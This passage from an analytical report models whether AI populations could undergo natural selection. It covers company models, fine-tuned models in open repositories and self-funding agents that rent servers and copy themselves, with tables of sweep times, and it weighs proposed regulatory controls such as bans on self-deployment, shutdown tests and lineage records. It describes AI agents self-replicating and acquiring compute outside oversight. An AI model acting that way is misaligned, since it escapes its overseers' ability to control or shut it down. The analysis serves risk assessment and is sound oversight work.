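The designers also limited how far selection could go. Each child gets its parent's caution with a random change, and the program then moves the value a fifth of the way back towards 0.5. The slope of children's caution on their parents' is 0.8, which is high, but the pull gets stronger the further a lineage moves from 0.5. If the nodes that reproduce are always 0.02 less cautious than average, the average will settle at 0.42. The nodes also check for new code every minute, so all 60 count as one individual for any trait in the code, because one update can change the whole fleet.

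### The three cases side by side

The example for self-funding AI agents has to use a hypothetical population. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, and each takes a week to earn the money for a copy and start it. Many would share a hosting company or a supplier of models, so *Ne* might be 1,000. Small models that took over household devices, as in the scenario Zhou and Freeman tested, would be more independent of each other, because nobody could shut them all off from one place.

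| | Company models | Fine-tuned models in open repositories | Self-funding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reproducers | 20 lines (assumed) | About 190,000 (counted) | 10,000 (assumed) |
| *Ne* | 10 (assumed) | About 150 (from counts) | 1,000 (assumed) |
| Generations per year | 3 (from release dates) | 4 (assumed) | 52 (assumed) |
| *s* | 10–100% (assumed) | 10–100% (assumed) | 10–100% (assumed) |
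| Inheritance channel | Reused data and methods, sometimes weights | Weights, then further training | Copied files |
| Copies that keep a trait | 70% (assumed) | 85% for licence, 77% for task (counted) | 99% (assumed) |
| Who selects | Developers and customers | Developers looking for a model to adapt | Customers, server prices and security measures |
| Time before the environment changes | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
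| Generations in that time | 0.9 | 1.2 | 16 |
| ***Ne* × *s*** | 1 to 10 | 15 to 150 | 100 to 1,000 |
| **Sweep time, 10% advantage** | 21 years | 64 years | 3.7 years |
| **Sweep time, 100% advantage** | 2.9 years | 8.8 years | 6 months |

The sweep times assume that every copy keeps the trait, so real sweeps would take longer, especially for company models. At the low end for company models, *Ne* × *s* is only 1, and chance would often decide the outcome long before 21 years had passed.

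Self-funding agents would be numerous enough, and their copies would inherit enough, for natural selection. In 3.6 months, a variant that left twice as many copies as the others could rise from one agent in 10,000 to more than 80 percent of the population, though one with a 10 percent advantage would still be below one in 1,000. But a more basic condition fails first, because the average agent has to earn enough to leave at least one copy before it stops, and most of the agents with published accounts don't.

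### What a tenfold change does

Most of these inputs are guesses, so the table shows which of them matter. Each cell gives the sweep times for advantages of 10 and 100 percent, except in the last row, where the advantages are 1 and 10 percent.

| Change | Company models | Open repositories | Self-funding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 years / 2.9 years | 64 years / 8.8 years | 3.7 years / 6 months |
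| Ten times as many generations per year | 2.1 years / 3.5 months | 6.4 years / 11 months | 4.5 months / 19 days |
| Ten times as many reproducers | 37 years / 5.1 years | 76 years / 10 years | 4.6 years / 8 months |
| A tenth of the advantage | 200 years / 21 years | 610 years / 64 years | 36 years / 3.7 years |

Generation time matters far more than the number of reproducers, and adding reproducers slightly lengthens a sweep. For company models, ten times as many generations would bring the strongest variants just inside the 3.6-month limit, but every line would need a new release about every 12 days.

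In open repositories, a model would need a new generation every nine days, which is hard to imagine for anything that requires training but quite possible for a skill file. Even at that rate, a variant that doubled its number of copies each generation would take 11 months to complete a sweep. A skill can become common sooner if it starts in a collection that many people already copy. From a starting share of one in 150, it would reach half the population in about seven generations, or just over two months. For instructions and skills, strong selection could easily fit into the time available already, but that depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

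Errors in *Ne* have less effect. If the figure for open repositories were 15 instead of 150, a variant with a 10 percent advantage would be only about three times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but a variant with a 100 percent advantage would still do well. A tenfold error for self-funding agents would leave *Ne* × *s* at 10 or more.

A trait that stays useful ten times as long as the typical one, for example because it works with any model, has three years to spread. That is barely enough for a company model with a 100 percent advantage and far too little for fine-tuned models. It is plenty for self-funding agents with a 100 percent advantage, but somewhat short of the 3.7 years they would need with a 10 percent advantage.

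For self-funding agents, though, the outcome depends heavily on income and costs. If the agent behind samiopenlife had earned ten times as much, it would have covered about a fifth of its costs, still too little to survive on. If its costs had also been a tenth as high, it would have earned about twice what it spent and could have paid for copies with the surplus. The price of running an agent of a given ability has been falling, and agents are getting better at paid work, so a population that can't support itself today may soon be able to.

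### What Rana and Singh would measure

Müller and colleagues quote Boudry's complaint that they overstate "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". Neither side gives a unit for that distance. Rana and Singh want to give regulators a repeatable way to decide when an AI system can evolve well enough to need special controls. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing procedures, which mostly examine a model's intended use, abilities, transparency and security. The assessment would cover whether the system around the model contains a working evolutionary loop.

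They list five properties to assess. Each corresponds to something in the calculations above, but the assessment they describe would show only whether the property is present.

| Property | Related quantity | Figure still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system can replicate or start instances by itself | Number of reproducers and generation time | How many reproduce independently, and how often |
| Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions | Inheritance channel and heritability | How closely copies resemble their parents |
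| The system can vary, for example by rewriting, merging or modifying itself | Supply of variants | How often copies differ, and how often a difference helps |
| Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, markets, survival or evasion favour some variants | *s*, and who does the selecting | How many more copies a favoured variant leaves |
| The system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or institutional workflows | Access to resources | How long it takes to obtain hardware for a copy |

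The assessment leaves out *Ne* and how long the environment stays stable, so it can't distinguish between populations that will behave very differently. The video-sharing fleet has all five properties, since its nodes rent servers, start children, pass on their caution with mutations, and survive or die depending on their income. Yet it goes through only about one generation in the time METR's horizons take to double, and only one number, between 0.35 and 0.9, can evolve. A population of capable agents that copied themselves hourly would get the same assessment.

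Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness to show why the matter is urgent. In this system, an agent improves its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. This provides variation and persistence, but a single agent that revises itself has no rivals to outreproduce. Unless several versions compete to become the basis for the next one, this process is closer to learning, or to the redesign that Lo and Zhao model.

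Besides banning unsupervised self-deployment and requiring sandboxing and shutdown tests, their release rules forbid a system to acquire cloud computing by itself. Developers must also sign each variant, be able to revoke it, and have someone independent log its high-risk actions. There is a good case for such rules because an inspector can check whether an agent can rent a server, whereas measuring a 1 percent advantage can take hundreds of thousands of agents. A ban on renting servers also works before there is any population to measure, and would stop self-funding agents at the step where they now fail.

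The rules fit open repositories much less well. People do the copying there, so agents don't need to deploy themselves, and a developer can't revoke a file that thousands of others have already downloaded. Rana and Singh's most useful proposal for such populations is that developers of high-impact agents should keep lineage records for audits, covering prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. If the records also included start and stop dates and the results of a few standard tasks, auditors could estimate the missing quantities.
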